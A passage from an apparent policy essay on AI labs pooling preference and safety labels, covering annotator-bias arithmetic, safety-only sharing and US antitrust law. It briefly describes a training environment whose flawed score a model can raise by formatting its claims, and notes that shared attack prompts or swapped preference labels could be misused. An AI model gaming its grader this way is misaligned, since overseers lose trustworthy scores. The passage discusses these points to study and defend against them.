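To collect opinions from more countries, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree (*Collective alignment*, 2025). It compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time and disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The model had learned from human preference data, which may have made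 the agreement look stronger than it was.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes the rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. Coyne would probably treat the participants' views as evidence rather than as an authority, since OpenAI never agreed to be bound by them. OpenAI published the responses, so a rival lab that disagrees with its decisions can use the same data to make its own.

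### Whether the leading labs use any of it

There seems to be no public evidence that any leading lab trains its main models on PRISM, Community Alignment or the open environments. Zhang and colleagues don't mention a Meta product trained on their data, and Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for their comparison. Labs disclose little about their training, so one could use open data without mentioning it. OpenAI's survey has a clear way to affect its products, because *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company uses the Spec as a framework for training.

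No leading labs appear to have announced a consortium for pooling training labels. The nearest thing is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds outside safety research and has a voluntary agreement for sharing information, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that few details of the agreement are public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Forum to share signs that someone is distilling their models. They have a common interest in stopping this, but may not have one in improving each other's models.

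### When averaging helps

Pooling should reduce bias if each group of annotators errs in its own way. Suppose four labs use four different pools of annotators to score answers about whether Anna should consult her parents. Each pool's average score differs somewhat from the score that the whole public would give. Call this difference the pool's bias, and suppose that biases vary around zero with variance v, the average squared bias. If the labs average the scores of n pools, and the biases of any two pools have correlation ρ, the variance that remains is:

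v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the four pools are independent, their correlation is 0, which leaves 0.25v and halves the typical bias. If the correlation is 0.8, v × (1 + 3 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.85v remains, and the typical bias shrinks by only 8%.

| Correlation between pools' biases | Variance left with 4 pools | Variance left with 20 pools |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25v | 0.05v |
| 0.2 | 0.40v | 0.24v |
| 0.5 | 0.63v | 0.53v |
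| 0.8 | 0.85v | 0.81v |

If the correlation between pools is 0.8, going from four pools to twenty barely helps. Pooling therefore works only if the annotators differ. Nobody seems to have published the correlation for real vendors' pools. It could be high if vendors recruit the same people, screen them in the same way or have workers who rely on the same chatbots. Having to choose among similar answers would raise it further, even if the annotators had very different beliefs.

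Pooling is meant to correct shared blind spots, but it can also create them, because it gives every lab the same remaining bias. Before pooling, one model might tell Anna to get her parents' blessing while the other three say the decision is hers. If she asks all four, she can see that the question is open to dispute. Once the labs train on the same average, all four models may give the same answer, and if it is wrong, she will see no disagreement that might lead her to question it. When the pools are highly correlated, each lab gets slightly better labels but loses most of what made its model different.

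Averaging labels equally can also waste expertise. Suppose one pool consists of accountants, and the variance of its bias on tax questions is 0.2v, while the other three pools each have a variance of v. If their biases are independent, averaging all four gives a variance of (0.2v + 3v) / 16 = 0.2v, so the lab that hired the accountants gains nothing. Giving the accountants five times the weight of each other pool reduces the variance to 0.125v, but the labs would first have to know whose labels are best. Datasets that keep each person's ratings separate, as PRISM and Community Alignment do, let each lab choose its own weights.

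This calculation applies to judgments, such as scores for an answer, but not to missing examples. If only one of four vendors thought of a fraudster who poses as the victim's grandchild, the shared collection would still contain its examples, and every lab could train on them. Sharing unusual examples therefore looks more useful than averaging judgments.

Labs can also use each other's annotators and researchers to test models instead of training them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. An outside test can reveal a blind spot without giving both models the same training data.

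### Sharing only safety labels

As a compromise, labs could share safety labels and keep capability labels private. They compete on capabilities such as giving tax advice, but gain little when a rival's model helps a criminal. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, safety precautions slow a team down, so making safety data cheaper by sharing it might also make labs less tempted to neglect safety.

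The compromise works only if labs can tell the two kinds of label apart. A refusal to help falsify Anna's moving date is clearly about safety, and three points for her August 2027 deadline are clearly about capability. But rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty makes it both more honest and more useful, as does training it in an environment that teaches it not to cheat its grader. One environment in Hugging Face's catalog has a deliberately flawed score, which a model can raise by formatting its claims a certain way, and separate checks that detect this. A lab could use it to study dishonesty or to build better graders for its commercial products.

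Labs would probably disagree about these mixed cases, and each would have an incentive to classify its most valuable data as capability data. They could start with a short list of clear safety categories, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Even then, a prompt can reveal an unreleased product. If lab A contributes attacks on an agent that makes bank transfers, its rivals will guess that it is building one. Lab A could remove such details or wait to share the data until it has released the agent.

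People also worry that publishing refusal rules would help attackers. There is little direct evidence either way, but the danger probably depends on what labs publish. The guidelines that Surge accidentally exposed allowed a chatbot to explain in general terms how intruders avoid security. A burglar who read them would know to ask in general terms, but could also learn this by asking the chatbot a few questions. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their broad principles.

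Prompts that have worked against a model are much more dangerous. An attack that fools A's model may also fool B's, so publishing it before B has fixed the problem would expose B's users. Preference comparisons that rank a harmless answer above a harmful one are also risky, because anyone can swap the labels and train an openly available model to prefer the harmful answer. It is therefore safer to share working attacks and answers that contain dangerous instructions only within a closed group, while labs can publish general rules and harmless examples of good refusals.

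Deciding what counts as safe is harder because shared labels would apply the same standard to everyone. This is a small problem for fraud, which almost nobody wants a chatbot to assist, but a bigger one for sexual content or jokes about religion, on which people disagree. OpenAI's survey found its largest gaps on similar subjects. A consortium of American labs would have trouble assembling a panel that represents all their users, and the labs might not want to be bound by the panel's decisions. They could avoid some of the problem by sharing the individual ratings and letting each lab set its own standard.

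Money is a smaller obstacle. If each comparison in Community Alignment took five minutes, the annotators would have earned between about $0.5 million and $1.7 million in total at Meta's rates of $28 to $90 an hour, a tiny fraction of what a leading lab spends on human data. The labs may still fail to pay for shared data because each would prefer that others do it. Suppose a collection of fraud prompts costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five labs. No lab would buy it alone. All five would gain if each paid $2 million, but each would gain even more if the other four paid for it. A closed consortium can exclude labs that don't contribute, but anyone can use an open dataset, so a government, a charity or one unusually generous lab may have to fund it.

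### What competition law allows

A group of rivals that shares labels also has to consider competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. This is called the per se rule. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. Applying these standards to labeling suggests roughly the following:

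| What the labs do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| One lab decides on its own to publish its labels | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Several labs fund a set of red-team prompts, and each decides how to use it | Rule of reason |
| They agree on how much to pay annotators | Price fixing, illegal per se |
| They agree that A will sell tax products and B legal ones | Market division, illegal per se |
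| They agree to delay any model that fails a shared test | Possibly an output restriction, which courts usually treat as illegal per se |

Labs could split the labeling work and still compete with each other. One lab could label tax questions and another legal questions, as long as both could use all the labels and sell whatever they liked. Sharing a finished set of fraud prompts is also much safer than discussing release dates or pay rates, because those discussions could help rivals avoid competing.

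Labs can still face antitrust risk when they use a common supplier. Lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke conspiracy when rivals coordinate through a company they all deal with. In the best-known example, a US appeals court ruled in 2000 that the retailer Toys "R" Us had organized an agreement among toy makers not to sell certain toys to discount warehouse clubs. Each toy maker had gone along on the understanding that its competitors would too. If Mercor told several labs that all of them would stop paying accountants more than $90 an hour, and they went along on that understanding, a court could see a similar agreement. By contrast, a lab that learns a rival's plans through an ordinary leak, such as from a careless project manager, may face a trade-secret claim, but it hasn't agreed with the rival to do anything.

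Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of some joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Felstead thinks well-designed AI safety projects could qualify. Pooled labels seem like a good candidate because the act covers experiments and the exchange of research information. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a promise to delay models.

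Labs also can't assume that a court will accept safety as an excuse for competing less. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) describes a Supreme Court case about engineers whose professional code banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A consortium would be in a stronger position if it could show that sharing labels improves products and that its members still compete.

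Labs have asked for clearer rules. In 2024 Anthropic urged regulators to issue guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. That December, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies asked for public comments on new guidance on February 23, 2026, according to the Mercatus Center, and ProMarket reports that they specifically raised data sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) noted in its comments that some US technology companies wanted guidance on AI collaborations. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said his team discussed information-sharing by AI companies "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

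In July 2026 Senators Schiff and Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would create an exemption for sharing information about AI security risks and for limited delays to address them. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition. Google supported the bill in a statement published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). A similar House proposal, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would require sharing to be "in good faith" and only for security purposes. Red-team prompts might fit such an exemption, but labels about politeness or political balance probably wouldn't.

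An antitrust exemption has become more controversial because labs want one for a coordinated slowdown. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which it said could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Its headline suggests that the administration thinks they want to keep competitors out. The FTC's chair has also questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

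Pooling labels doesn't require any lab to slow down, so it may not need an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

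Labs that want more certainty can describe a specific project to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to challenge the project. The department answers in a business review letter. It issued several of these quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. A favorable letter makes government action much less likely but doesn't rule it out. It also wouldn't stop customers or annotators from suing, so a cautious consortium would still keep pay, prices and release dates out of its meetings.
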